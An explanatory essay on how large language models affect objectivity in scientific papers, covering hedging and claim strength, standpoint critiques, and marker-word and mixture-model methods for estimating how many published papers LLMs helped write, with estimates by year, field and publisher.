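# Large language models in scientific writing and their effect on objectivity

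## What objectivity means in a scientific paper, and where language models enter

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns statistical patterns in how words follow one another from large amounts of text, then uses those patterns to write or rewrite text on request. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. Researchers in every field now use them to translate, polish and draft scientific papers. Most readers of a paper never see the laboratory or the raw data behind it, so they rely on the author's sentences being objective.

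"Objective" can mean several things, and an LLM can help with one while harming another. When an LLM edits a paper by an author with shaky English, the same edit may make the writing clearer and a claim bolder than the data support.

### One paper, from notes to publication

In an invented example, a team at a clinic in Recife, Brazil, wants to know whether evening walks lower blood pressure. They randomly assign 120 adults with raised readings to a walking programme or their usual routine. After twelve weeks, systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) has fallen by 4 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) more in the walkers than in the others. The 95% confidence interval, a range that indicates how precise this estimate is, runs from 0.5 to 7.5 mmHg. The team now has a table of numbers and some pages of notes in Portuguese.

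One author might use a model for drafting, pasting in the table and notes and asking for a Results section. The model's output then determines which number comes first, which verb describes the change and which caveats appear. Another author might write the section in Portuguese and ask for a translation, which also involves choices. The Portuguese *pode reduzir* can become "can lower", which means that walking definitely has this ability, or "may lower", which leaves room for doubt. A co-author who already writes in English may ask only for polishing, meaning better language with no change of content.

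When a language model polishes a text, the author can compare the result with their own version, but when it drafts the text, the author has no earlier version that records what they meant. In practice the two uses overlap, since a request to make a paragraph "sound more convincing" can lead the model to change the substance as well as the style.

An author may ask a model to summarise earlier trials for the introduction. If the author hasn't read those trials, they can't notice when the summary gets one wrong. In peer review, a journal asks other specialists to judge the manuscript before publication, and a reviewer short of time may have a model summarise the manuscript or write part of the report. Models could well have drafted a paper, summarised the literature it rests on and helped to assess it, with people signing at each step.

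### Three senses of objectivity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Scientific Objectivity*, by Julian Reiss and Jan Sprenger, describes four conceptions of objectivity: faithfulness to facts, freedom from value judgements, freedom from personal bias, and objectivity as a feature of a community's practices. In a written paper, the second and third both mean roughly that authors keep their wishes and interests out of the account, so merging them leaves three senses.

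A workable definition of objectivity for scientific papers is that a claim should be as firm and as broad as the evidence behind it. Readers can judge that, at least in part, from the paper itself. The most natural definition is that an objective claim describes the facts correctly, but nobody can check a claim against the facts directly. Observations bear on a theory only with the help of further assumptions, such as that the blood-pressure cuffs are accurate, and the same data can fit more than one theory.

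Objectivity can also mean prose free of personal leaning and promotion. Philosophers discuss this mostly as the value-free ideal, under which scientists should keep moral, political and personal values out of how they gather evidence and accept theories. In a well-known objection, Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that no evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has already made an ethical judgement about how bad it would be to be wrong. Gregor Betz answered sixty years later that scientists can largely avoid this judgement by stating their uncertainty carefully. Someone writing up a trial, for example, can report how uncertain the result is and let readers weigh the risks, instead of weighing the risks for them by presenting the result as fact. Promotion is a more everyday leaning, and words like "remarkable" creep in because authors want their papers published and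 cited.

The wish to keep scientists' own influence out of their work is fairly recent. Daston and Galison (1992), in *The Image of Objectivity*, trace it to the mid-nineteenth century, when makers of scientific atlases turned to photographs and self-recording instruments. Scientists admired the machines for having no will with which to interfere, and in 1878 the French physiologist E. J. Marey hoped that graphs would replace language altogether. Earlier atlas makers had cared just as much about accuracy, but they took pride in using their judgement to choose the typical specimen, so accuracy and this "mechanical" objectivity are separate ideals.

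An LLM is only weakly similar to a photographic plate, although neither has a career to advance or a pet theory. The plate records the specimen in front of the lens, whereas an LLM that describes the walking trial draws its wording from what the author typed in and from texts that other people wrote about other things. Those people had leanings of their own.

The remaining sense is openness to checking by others, which makes objectivity a property of a community more than of any one scientist. The philosopher Helen Longino wrote in 1990 that a method of inquiry is objective "to the degree that it permits transformative criticism". Data never settle a question without background assumptions, and people seldom state the ones they take for granted, so critics who don't share those assumptions are needed to expose them. Longino's *How Values Can Be Good for Science* lists what a community needs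 for this: venues for criticism, a readiness to change in response to it, public standards, and a tempered equality of intellectual authority. Longino also notes that assumptions shared by the whole community go uncriticized, and may even come out stronger for having survived.

Freedman (2009) objects that objectivity on this account amounts to agreement among people about standards that depend on their context. This is a reasonable objection to a complete theory of objectivity, since a whole community can agree and be wrong. It is a much weaker objection to the modest requirement that readers be able to check a paper, which means that authors describe what they did, share their data where they can and name the tools they used.

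Researchers disagree about whether AI tools can fit into such a system. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, starts from the view that collaborative science depends on trust between people who can answer for what they do, because no one can check everything a colleague knows. An opaque AI tool can't answer for anything. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that empirical science done only by humans always involves uncertainty too, so demanding full transparency of AI before trusting its output may be asking too much. The dispute is easier to settle for writing than for data analysis, because a person can check a sentence against the results table without knowing how the model produced it, though someone still has to do the checking and answer for it.

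### Hedges, boosters and the strength of a claim

Authors show how far they stand behind a claim mainly through small words. The linguist Ken Hyland has spent years counting them. Hyland (2005), in *Stance and engagement*, defines hedges as devices like "possible", "might" and "perhaps", with which a writer holds back full commitment. Boosters are words like "clearly", "obviously" and "demonstrate", with which a writer expresses certainty. In 240 research articles from eight fields, 1.4 million words in all, there were 14.5 hedges per thousand words and 5.8 boosters. Fields differed a great deal:

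| Field | Hedges per 1,000 words | Boosters per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 20.0 | 7.1 |
| Philosophy | 18.5 | 9.7 |
| Microbiology | 13.6 | 3.9 |
| Physics | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| Mechanical engineering | 8.2 | 5.0 |

So there is no single correct amount of caution. Hyland also counted "attitude markers" such as "remarkable" and "unfortunately", at 6.4 per thousand words. These express a feeling about a result rather than a degree of confidence in it, and promotion is easiest to see in them.

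Hedges also have a social use because they leave readers room to dispute an interpretation, whereas boosters leave less room for other views, as Hyland (2008) notes in *Persuasion, Interaction and the Construction of Knowledge*. Writers don't always choose between the two based on the evidence. One sociologist told Hyland of "building a façade of authority" and of wanting to stand behind the work even when uncertain. Another thought that nobody gets to know the work of people who use words like "suggest". Authors were inflating their claims for career reasons long before language models could do so for them.

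How firmly a writer asserts a finding is one half of claim strength. The other half is how broadly, that is, for which people, places and times. Here is the result of the walking trial written three ways:

- "Evening walking may possibly be associated with some change in blood pressure."
- "Over twelve weeks, systolic pressure fell by 4 mmHg more in the walking group than in the comparison group (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 7.5)."
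- "Evening walking clearly lowers blood pressure."

The evidence supports the sentence with the figures. "May possibly be associated" is too weak, because the team assigned people at random and so has grounds for crediting the difference to the programme. "Clearly lowers" is too strong, and deleting "clearly" would barely help, because the present tense, with no mention of who walked or for how long, turns a result about 120 adults at one clinic into a rule about everybody. Reiss and Sprenger point out that the conclusion of a randomised trial holds for the particular conditions of that trial, and that applying it in a new setting always takes further judgement. The lower end of the interval is also only half a millimetre of mercury, a reduction that would hardly matter to a patient.

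The accurate sentence has no hedge and needs none, because it covers only what happened to these people. A hedge belongs where the author generalises beyond the data, as in "A similar programme may help other adults with raised readings." A count of hedges therefore measures how cautious a text is, but readers have to check the results to find out whether the caution is in the right place.

An impersonal tone is an even poorer guide to objectivity. Many scientists keep "I" and "we" out of their papers, and Hyland treats this as a stance, one that suggests the results would be the same whoever did the work. A biologist in the interviews said that "it shouldn't really matter who did what". Perhaps it shouldn't, but leaving out the pronoun doesn't make the results any less dependent on who did the work. "Evening walking clearly lowers blood pressure" has no "we" in it but overstates the trial,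 while "We saw a modest fall, and we don't know whether it would last" is personal and accurate. The physics papers in Hyland's collection had 5.5 self-mentions per thousand words, the same as the marketing papers, against 1.0 in mechanical engineering, but it would be odd to conclude that physicists are less objective than engineers. An LLM can produce a detached academic tone in seconds, however strong or weak the evidence is.

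### Whether a model has a standpoint

Messeri and Crockett (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* that scientists are prone to mistake this kind of detachment for objectivity. They reviewed what scientists had published about their hopes for AI, two of which concern the writing and judging of papers. Scientists hope for an "Oracle" that would summarise the literature without a human reader's bias, and an "Arbiter" that would assess manuscripts without favouritism.

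Messeri and Crockett start from the idea of a standpoint, a perspective that comes from a person's social position, training and experience. Standpoints influence which questions scientists ask and which answers they accept. When nearly all scientists came from similar backgrounds, they believed they had no standpoint, and the mistake became visible only once people from other backgrounds joined them. Messeri and Crockett hold that AI tools embed the standpoints of their developers and training data. A scientist who believes that such a tool has no standpoint, or that it can represent every standpoint, has what they call an "illusion of objectivity". If many scientists rely on the same few tools, one perspective spreads through the literature while looking neutral. This is the weakness Longino identified, except that the shared assumption comes from software. On their account, better models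 would not remove the problem, because the error lies in what people believe about the tool.

This argument is conceptual, and the evidence Messeri and Crockett cite for it concerns people, not the effects of AI tools on science. For instance, cognitively diverse teams solve problems better, and ethnically diverse teams produce more highly cited work. Messeri and Crockett also allow that the risks may be low for routine tasks and for work within the user's own expertise. Polishing one's own paragraph seems much closer to these low-risk uses than asking a model to summarise a literature one hasn't read. But they caution that a monoculture can grow even when every user is competent, because the tools make people more productive and so increase the amount of work done with them.

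The main reply is that writing without AI was never neutral either. A contributor to Replication Index's *Against the "Against"* (2025), who is not a native speaker of English, uses AI to polish papers so that reviewers will judge the ideas and not the fluency. On this view, AI removes a bias that has long favoured native speakers. This is one researcher's testimony, but the unfairness it describes is plausible, and critics of AI polishing have to compare it with the existing biased system. The reply answers only part of the argument, though, because a model could end the penalty for awkward English and still nudge everyone towards one way of framing a result.

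A different reply is that the harm depends on how people design and use the tools. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) tests this in a simulation. Each simulated research team makes a series of yes-or-no decisions about method, and its score is the average of the decisions' contributions. Each contribution depends on the decision itself and on *K* others, so when *K* is large, improving one decision can make several others contribute less. Teams can adjust the decisions they have expertise in, copy a more successful neighbour, or ask an AI tool that advises on some of the decisions.

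When the AI gave every team the same advice, it helped only if teams could work on the AI's part of the problem more or less separately from the rest and relied on the advice in moderation. Otherwise the teams converged too early and did worse in the long run. Having the AI pick at random among several good answers did not widen those conditions. Advice fitted to each team's situation helped across a much broader range of problems, but the benefit depends on scientists documenting the tacit, local details the AI would need.

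The simulation covers the choice of research methods and doesn't include standpoints or prose, so it is more relevant to Messeri and Crockett's worry about narrowing methods than to their worry about a false look of neutrality. If its results apply to writing at all, the AI that gave uniform advice is the closest match to an assistant that gives every author the same house style, and that AI did harm outside a narrow set of conditions.

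## How the use of language models is estimated from published text

How far a shared house style has spread depends on how many papers language models have helped to write. Few authors say whether they used a model, so researchers estimate usage from the published text. These usage estimates give the share of papers, or of text, in a collection that a model has helped to write. Estimates for 2024 range from 12% to 52%, mostly because researchers counted different things and used different methods.

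### Why researchers estimate collections and not single papers

A few published papers reveal the use of ChatGPT because they still contain "regenerate response", the label of a button in its interface. Most LLM-assisted text, meaning text that a model has polished, translated or drafted, has no such trace. If the abstract of the walking trial in Recife contained the word "crucial", a reader would learn almost nothing about whether a model was used, because plenty of people wrote "crucial" before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022.

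If "crucial" suddenly turns up in a much larger share of a million abstracts than in earlier years, something has changed, even though nobody can identify the abstracts responsible. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) takes this idea from studies of the Covid pandemic. Statisticians measured the pandemic's toll by comparing the number of deaths with the number expected from earlier years, without determining what killed each person. The paper likewise compares how often words appear with how often they would be expected to appear based on earlier years.

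### The marker-word gap

Kobak and colleagues started with 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. For each word and year, they calculated q, the share of abstracts that contained the word at least once. The method also needs p_human, the share there would have been if nobody had used a model. Nobody can observe p_human after 2022, so it has to be projected. For 2024, they took a word's share in 2022 and added twice its rise from 2021 to 2022, or nothing if the word had been falling. This was cautious, because treating a falling word as if it had stopped falling makes the gap between q and p_human smaller.

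The gap is q − p_human, the observed share of abstracts containing a word minus the projected share. In 2024 the word "potential" appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than projected. Rare words can't produce a gap that large, but their frequency can still rise by a large factor, as with "delves", which was 28 times as common as projected.

A word can become more common because of a new topic rather than a change in style, as "ebola" did in 2015 and "zika" did in 2017. To separate the two causes, Kobak and colleagues sorted every word with an unusual rise by hand, without looking at the year it came from. The words that rose during the pandemic were nearly all about content, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir". The researchers found 454 words with an unusual rise in 2024, compared with 190 at the height of the pandemic in 2021. Of the 454, 379 were style words that could appear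 in a paper on any subject, and two thirds of those style words were verbs. A marker word is a style word that became much more common after ChatGPT's release because models favour it.

Each gap between how many abstracts contain a word and how many would have without models gives a lower bound on usage. If the gap for "potential" is 5.2 points, then models must have helped with at least 5.2% of abstracts. Combining several words raises the lower bound, because an abstract counts if it contains any of them. Kobak and colleagues built one set of 291 rare marker words and another of ten common ones, including "across", "crucial" and "insights". The sets share no words, and they gave gaps of 13.6 and 13.4 points. People often quote the average, 13.5%, as the share of abstracts written with AI in 2024.

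The 13.5% figure is a minimum. An abstract polished by a language model adds nothing to the gap if it contains none of the listed words, or if it contains one, such as "crucial", that the author would have used anyway. Both cases must be common, especially for the set of common words, so the true share is above 13.5% by an amount that can't be calculated from the gap alone.

The accuracy of the gap also depends on the database. Kobak and colleagues had to remove publishers' boilerplate, such as copyright lines, from 286,744 abstracts, because when a journal starts adding a new line, its authors' vocabulary seems to change. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) uses a method that anyone can repeat: keyword searches of the full texts in Dimensions, a large multidisciplinary database, with the counts compared year by year. But Dimensions doesn't publish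 how many full texts it holds for each year. If it holds more for recent years, rare words will seem to spread even if nobody's writing has changed, because a rare word is more likely to appear in a whole paper than in an abstract.

### From a lower bound to an estimate

*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026), by two members of the same group and a new first author, tries to estimate the LLM use that the gap misses. It uses the full text of 1,194,287 papers in PubMed Central, an open archive of biomedical articles, and the same list of 379 marker words. To estimate p_human, it fits a straight line to each word's share from 2018 to 2022 and extends the line to later years.

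Let β be the share of papers that a model helped to write. Those papers contain a given marker word with frequency p_LLM, and all the others contain it with frequency p_human. The observed share is a blend of the two:

q = (1 − β) × p_human + β × p_LLM

Subtracting p_human from both sides leaves q − p_human = β × (p_LLM − p_human), and so

β = (q − p_human) / (p_LLM − p_human)

Researchers can count q and project p_human. They can't observe p_LLM, because nobody knows which papers had help. But p_LLM is a share, so it can't be more than 1. Putting 1 in its place makes the denominator as large as it could possibly be and the result as small as it could possibly be:

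β ≥ (q − p_human) / (1 − p_human)

Half of the abstracts from December 2025 contained the word "these" (q = 0.50), compared with a projected third (p_human = 0.33). The plain gap is 0.17, and the new bound is 0.17 / 0.67, or 0.25. Out of a hundred abstracts, 33 would have contained "these" anyway, so the word can't show whether a model was used on them. Of the other 67, 17 gained the word. If authors in the two groups are equally likely to use a model, then at least 17 in every 67, or about a quarter of all authors, did so.

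A quarter is still too low, because many assisted abstracts don't contain "these". So Holzwarth and colleagues, too, count papers that contain at least one word from a set. With a bigger set, almost every assisted paper contains at least one of the words, so p_LLM approaches 1 and the bound approaches β. But almost every unassisted paper then contains one as well, and as p_human approaches 1, the denominator shrinks towards zero and small errors in the projection cause large errors in the result. The researchers therefore tried 19 sets of different sizes, discarded any with a standard error above 2.5 percentage points, and chose the set with the highest remaining bound. For the chosen set, q was usually close to 1, and they treat the bound as a direct estimate.

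Their figures for whole papers show how a small denominator magnifies errors in the baseline. The share of papers containing at least one of a fixed set of words rose 12 points, from 83% in 2022 to 95% in 2025, yet the estimate of usage in 2025 is 68%. That estimate implies a projected human share of roughly 84% for 2025. If that projection should have been 90%, six points higher, the estimate would drop eighteen points to 0.05 / 0.10, or 50%.

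Holzwarth and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated data with known answers. They generated 100,000 artificial texts and 500 marker words, made each word 1.5 to 6 times as frequent in assisted texts as in human ones, and varied β from 0 to 1. The estimates were always within 2 percentage points of the truth. This is good evidence that the arithmetic works, including the step of picking the highest bound, which could have overshot. The test does not check the projection, because human writing never changed in the simulation, so the "before" frequencies were the correct baseline by construction.

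In *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, Saad and Ting (2026) found that the same calculation performed worse on the full text of real astronomy papers. With 38 marker words, it gave a usage estimate of 47% for 2025. With ten neutral words such as "galaxy", "redshift" and "observed", which there is no reason to expect language models to overuse, it gave 51% when the correct result was zero. The error arose because papers had become longer, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word at least once. The median astronomy paper grew from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025.

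Growth in the length of papers can seriously inflate estimates for whole papers, but it is much less of a worry for abstracts, which are short. Holzwarth and colleagues recognized that length mattered and repeated their analysis on random passages of 255 words, about the length of an abstract, so growing papers can't inflate those results. For 2024 they found signs of language model use in 32% of abstracts and 21% of passages from the main text. This supports the view that usage was widespread, but it can't confirm the estimate for whole papers because the analysis counted passages.

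### Modelling a mixture of human and model text

Putting 1 in place of p_LLM avoids having to know how models write. The alternative is to find out, by having a model write scientific text and counting its words. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, with 1,121,912 papers from January 2020 to September 2024. They came from arXiv and bioRxiv, two sites where researchers post papers before peer review, and from 15 Nature journals. The method has four steps:

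1. Take sentences from papers of 2020, when no author had ChatGPT. For each word, count the share of sentences that contain it. Call this share h.
2. Give a model paragraphs that humans wrote, have it reduce each one to an outline, and then have it write a new paragraph from the outline. Count each word's share again, and call it m. The outline matters because a model that sees only a title will invent results.
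3. For every sentence in the collection under study, multiply together h for each word that is present and 1 − h for each word that is absent. This gives H, the probability of such a sentence from a human author. Doing the same with m gives M, the probability of it from a model.
4. If a share α of all sentences comes from a model, the probability of seeing a given sentence is (1 − α) × H + α × M. Find the α that makes the whole collection most probable, which means the α with the largest sum, over all sentences, of log[(1 − α) × H + α × M].

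A made-up example shows why this method works for a collection of text but not for a single sentence. Suppose "pivotal" appears in one in a thousand human sentences and one in a hundred model sentences, and that models wrote a tenth of all sentences. Judging by that word alone, a sentence containing "pivotal" is about equally likely to have come from a person or a model, which is too weak a basis for accusing its author. But in a collection with thousands of such sentences, the word's overall frequency gives a good estimate of the share written by models.

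Liang and colleagues tested the method by mixing known amounts of model text, from none to 25%, into papers from 2022, before ChatGPT's release. The estimates were always within 3.5 percentage points of the true share. On real papers from November 2022, where the answer should be about zero, the method still gave between 2.4% and 3.4%, so a few points of any estimate are probably false positives. It also tends to overstate low shares and understate high ones. By September 2024, the estimate for computer science abstracts had reached 22.5%, close to the highest share tested.

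They also had a model proofread abstracts and measured them again, and the estimates rose by only about one percentage point. So the method mostly leaves out small grammar fixes and picks up heavier rewriting. There is no evidence on this distinction for the other three methods.

The main weakness of this method is the artificial text in step 2. Real authors use many models and prompts, and the estimate will be wrong if their assisted prose differs from the sample. For example, Holzwarth and colleagues compare two studies of this type, both on computer science abstracts from early 2024. Liang's group estimated 18%, and Geng and Trotta, who used their own prompts and model, estimated 35%.

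### Comparing rates of marker words

*The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles* (Siler, 2026) measures how often certain words appear in a text, while the methods described so far depend only on whether a word appears. The study covers the full text of 7.3 million articles that Elsevier, Frontiers, MDPI and PLoS published between 2020 and 2025. Siler collected 228 words whose frequency rose sharply after 2022 and scored each article by how often it uses them relative to its length, so longer papers don't automatically score higher.

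As Holzwarth and colleagues describe the method, it compares the distribution of scores for articles from before ChatGPT with that of later articles. The less the two overlap, the larger the share of articles counted as showing a model's influence. Siler estimates this share at 12% for 2023 and 57% for 2025, and Holzwarth and colleagues give 36% for 2024.

Critics object that this method assumes human and model-assisted papers never use marker words at the same rate. Some people have always been fond of "comprehensive" and "notably", and some authors delete such words after a model puts them in. The method can't distinguish a model-polished paper with a modest score from a human one, so its estimate is too low. The objection seems right, but it doesn't establish how much too low the estimate is, and a general drift in human vocabulary would push the estimate up by raising scores across all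 later papers.

### Surveys as an outside check

Surveys don't depend on word frequencies, though people may not answer them honestly. Holzwarth and colleagues collected ten surveys that asked about uses likely to leave a mark on the published text. In 2023, between 20% and 27% of respondents reported such uses. Results from late 2023 to mid-2024 ranged from 8% of 226 medical researchers, who were asked about writing, to 50% of 816 researchers in a broader sample, who were asked about fixing grammar or rephrasing. In the largest survey, 28% of 5,229 researchers said they had used AI to edit a paper. By mid-2025, over 70% of respondents to a survey by the publisher Wiley said they were using LLMs for help with writing.

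Holzwarth and colleagues find the surveys' agreement with their own figures reassuring, and suspect that people underreport their use. But the agreement is loose, because surveys count researchers, whereas most of the estimates count papers. A paper with six authors is LLM-assisted if one of them uses a model, and someone who has edited one paper with ChatGPT may have written five others without it. People who care about AI may also be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it. The surveys make it hard to believe that the true level in 2024 was anywhere near 13.5%, but they can't show whether 31% or 52% is closer to it.

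### Why the estimates for 2024 differ

The table lists the main estimates for 2024 from lowest to highest. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026), which provides one of them, tracked 12 marker words across six databases. Holzwarth and colleagues report the figures for Gray, Kousha and Thelwall, and Siler.

| Source | Text | What the figure counts | 2024 |
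|---|---|---|---|
| Gray | Full papers, all fields | Papers, lower bound | 12% |
| Kobak and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | Abstracts, lower bound | 13.5% |
| Kousha and Thelwall | Full papers, several databases | Papers, lower bound | 16% |
| Saad and Ting | Full astronomy papers | Papers | 20% |
| Liang and colleagues | Computer science abstracts, September | Sentences | 22.5% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | Abstracts | 31% |
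| Siler | Full papers, four publishers | Papers | 36% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Full biomedical papers | Papers | 52% |

The increase from 13.5% to 31% comes mostly from the method. Both figures are for biomedical abstracts and use the same list of marker words, but the higher one divides by 1 − p_human and uses the best set of words. The collections also differ, which probably explains part of the increase. The lower figure covers PubMed as a whole, and the higher one covers open-access papers with the standard sequence of introduction, methods, results and discussion. Gray's 12% and Kousha and Thelwall's 16% also suggest that the method matters. Both come from full papers but are still low because they use the plain gap.

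The estimate is higher for whole papers (52%) than for abstracts (31%) because whole papers include more text. A paper whose authors used a model to polish only the discussion counts toward the first estimate but not the second. In 2024 the estimates for single sections of biomedical papers ranged from 29% to 43%. The estimate for whole papers was higher than any of these, as it must be if different authors use models on different sections. Some of the difference may also come from papers growing longer, as they did in astronomy.

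The share of sentences written by models doesn't show how many abstracts contain model-written text. If models wrote 22.5% of the sentences in computer science abstracts, they could have written every sentence in 22.5% of the abstracts, or 22.5% of the sentences in each one.

"At least 13.5% of abstracts" and "about 52% of papers" can both be true. Of the two higher biomedical figures, the 31% for abstracts is better supported. The 52% is plausible, but it depends entirely on the baseline for long documents, where the test on neutral words failed.

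### Baselines, fading words and grammar fixes

Every method depends on an estimate of how people would have written without language models, which can't be observed after late 2022. Saad and Ting fitted their statistical model to the same papers and words with three different baselines. If the use of marker words would have kept rising as it did before 2020, 54% of astronomy papers in 2025 show signs of language model use. If the rise would have stopped in 2020, the share is about 80%. A baseline that follows the neutral words gives a figure in between. Most other studies use one baseline and report an error margin that doesn't include uncertainty about that baseline.

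People are also starting to use the models' vocabulary in speech. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed 737,083 hours of podcast conversation, screened to leave out scripted speech. Words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common after its release. In a separate experiment with 496 people, participants used a chatbot's words after a short chat with it, even after a distracting task. An author who has picked up "showcase" in this way will write it without using a model, and the methods will count the paper as assisted. Kobak and colleagues and Holzwarth and colleagues think that this effect is small and slow compared with direct editing. That assumption is reasonable, given how abruptly vocabulary changed in written text, but it becomes less safe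 each year.

Authors also avoid marker words, which lowers the estimates. "Delve" became notorious in early 2024, and its use has fallen since. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *The extent to which artificial intelligence is used in biomedical research articles* (2025), Geng and Trotta found that the use of "advancement" began to decline in late 2024, possibly because authors were telling the models to leave out such clichés. Kobak and colleagues add that native English speakers may be better at spotting and deleting words that models overuse. If so, some of the difference in estimated use between countries comes from how well authors remove these words.

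Word counts alone can't show how many papers were written with a model's help, because the total also depends on how often each assisted paper uses the marker words. If marker words are 1.5 times as common in a collection as normal, models may have helped with every paper and raised the rate 1.5 times in each, or helped with a quarter of the papers and tripled the rate in those. To separate the two, Saad and Ting measure the rate in 392 papers whose authors state that they used a model. They estimate that these papers used marker words at 3.5 times the normal rate in 2023 but only 1.5 times by 2026, so anyone who assumed a constant rate would mistake the weaker trace for a fall in use.

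These declared papers also support the premise that marker words go with model use. They contain marker words at 2.6 to 6.8 times the normal rate and neutral words at nearly the normal rate. Similarly, *Lexical Diffusion* (2026), a study of one ophthalmology journal, found that articles whose authors disclosed AI help had more marker words in their discussion sections, but no more of the ordinary academic terms used for comparison. But authors who disclose AI use may write differently from users who don't. If they use marker words twice as heavily as undisclosed users, Saad and Ting's estimate for 2025 rises by 22 points, and if half as heavily, it falls by 4.

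The estimates don't show what the model did, and this is the limitation that matters most for objectivity. In Wang's 2026 news report *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* ("90% of biomedical papers show signs of AI assistance"), Gray points out that the tools can't distinguish text that a model generated outright from text whose grammar it corrected. Liang and colleagues' proofreading test partly addresses this, but it can't separate a translated paragraph from a drafted one. NTU Singapore's *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026) describes work by Richard She, who used a detector that labels individual passages. It classed at least one passage as AI-written in 12.4% of biomedical papers from 2025, while Holzwarth and colleagues' estimate for that year is 77%. Some of the difference may be passages that the detector missed, and some may be papers in which a model only corrected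 the English. Those papers count towards the 77% as much as papers in which a model wrote the discussion from a results table.

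## Who uses language models for writing, and for what

A usage estimate for a whole database doesn't distinguish a paper that a model translated in Seoul from one whose discussion a model drafted in London. Separate estimates for fields, countries and sections of papers make some of these distinctions. Surveys and chatbot companies' records also show what authors asked the models to do, which word counts can't.

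### Levels in 2025

In the open-access biomedical papers that Holzwarth and colleagues studied, the share with signs of a model's help rose from 19% in 2023 to 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025, and it reached 89% among papers published in December 2025. The figures for abstracts, which depend less on an uncertain baseline, rose from 9% in 2023 to 53% in 2025 and 68% in December 2025. Siler estimates 57% for 2025, based on articles from four publishers in many fields. Saad and Ting estimate 54% for astronomy, and their estimate stayed at or above 36% when they varied their assumptions. Current use is probably higher, because authors finish papers months before journals publish them.

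According to Wang, other researchers caution that the biomedical papers may not represent the whole literature. Among the articles with traces of a language model, Siler found that the model's contribution ranged from slight influence to writing most or all of the text.

### Differences between fields

In September 2024, Liang and colleagues estimated that models had substantially altered or written 22.5% of the sentences in computer science abstracts, 18.0% in electrical engineering and 7.7% in mathematics. The figure for 15 Nature journals was 8.9%. Since the method gives a few per cent even for papers written before ChatGPT, use among mathematicians was probably lower than 7.7%. Within computer science, first authors who posted three or more preprints a year had a slightly higher share (22.9%) than those who posted fewer (20.0%), which may mean that pressure to publish quickly encourages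 use.

Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, compared a wider range of subjects and more recent papers. They searched the full texts of 1.25 million articles that the open-access publisher MDPI brought out between 2021 and 2025 for 80 words that models may favour. For each word, they calculated how much the share of a journal's articles containing it had grown from 2021 to 2025, and then they averaged the 80 changes. These are some of the 73 largest journals:

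| MDPI journal | Average rise, 2021 to 2025 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| *Information*; *Journal of Risk and Financial Management* | 12 |
| *Sustainability* | 11 |
| *Education*; *Electronics* | 10 |
| *Mathematics*; *Foods* | 7 |
| *Religions*; *Journal of Clinical Medicine* | 5 |
| *Cancers*; *Viruses* | 4 |
| *Universe* (fundamental and applied physics) | 2 |

The average combines words like "underscores", which went from appearing in 0.8% of all the articles to 22.8%, with a few that became rarer, so a rise of 12 points doesn't mean that 12% of authors used a model. The average is only useful for ranking journals, and even the ranking could be wrong if articles lengthened more in some journals than in others.

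The evidence on the social sciences conflicts. He and Bu (2025, *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*) applied the mixture method of Liang and colleagues to the abstracts of 5.2 million papers in 5,114 leading journals and found that language model use grew most in the physical sciences and less in the social sciences. An earlier study of titles and abstracts by Kousha and Thelwall also found smaller increases in the social sciences, arts and humanities than in science and engineering. But the MDPI journals on finance and education are near the top of the ranking.

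Part of the conflict comes from the categories. He and Bu's "physical sciences" include computer science and engineering, where use is heavy in every comparison, so their result is weak evidence about physics itself. The rest may come from the publisher, because authors who choose an MDPI journal on education may differ from others in the field. In economics, UMass Amherst's *Study Finds Accelerating Adoption of AI Language Models in Economics Research Papers* describes marked and accelerating uptake.

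There is much less evidence on the humanities. *Religions* was the only humanities journal large enough for Thelwall and Kousha to include, and its rise was below average. They suggest that humanities scholars value an author's own voice and subtle phrasing, which seems plausible, but one journal can't establish it. There is even less evidence on law, since none of the 73 journals is a law journal and He and Bu's four broad domains don't show law separately.

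Mathematicians seem to use models less for writing than computer scientists do, though the MDPI journal *Mathematics* is in the middle of the ranking. Thelwall and Kousha wonder whether dense formulas are hard to translate and whether models' vague phrasing suits subjects that rely on exact definitions, but they offer this explanation mainly for *Universe* and didn't test it. Attitudes could also matter, since the *Annals of Mathematics* is among the very few journals that refuse papers generated with AI. Thelwall and Kousha see low uptake as a possible problem because authors in those fields who need language help may not be getting it.

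Usage can differ as much within a discipline as between disciplines. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) gives a conservative usage estimate of 18.8% for 2025, but 34.6% for construction journals and 12.9% for journals on geotechnical engineering, the study of soil and rock. The gap could reflect different customs in preparing manuscripts, slower reviewing in the geotechnical journals or a different share of authors who write English as an additional language, and the data can't separate these causes. Every ranking of fields has the same problem, because a field's usage estimate depends on who its authors are and where they live, as well as on the subject.

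Use also differs between publishers. He and Bu found more model-written text at MDPI and Frontiers, which publish only open-access journals, than at Elsevier, Springer Nature or Wiley. They suggest that fast review and reliance on author fees may go along with heavier use. Siler likewise found elevated rates at young for-profit publishers, and higher rates at lower-ranked institutions than at elite universities. If authors at lower-ranked institutions, or authors who need help with English, send more of their papers to these publishers, that would explain some of the difference between publishers.

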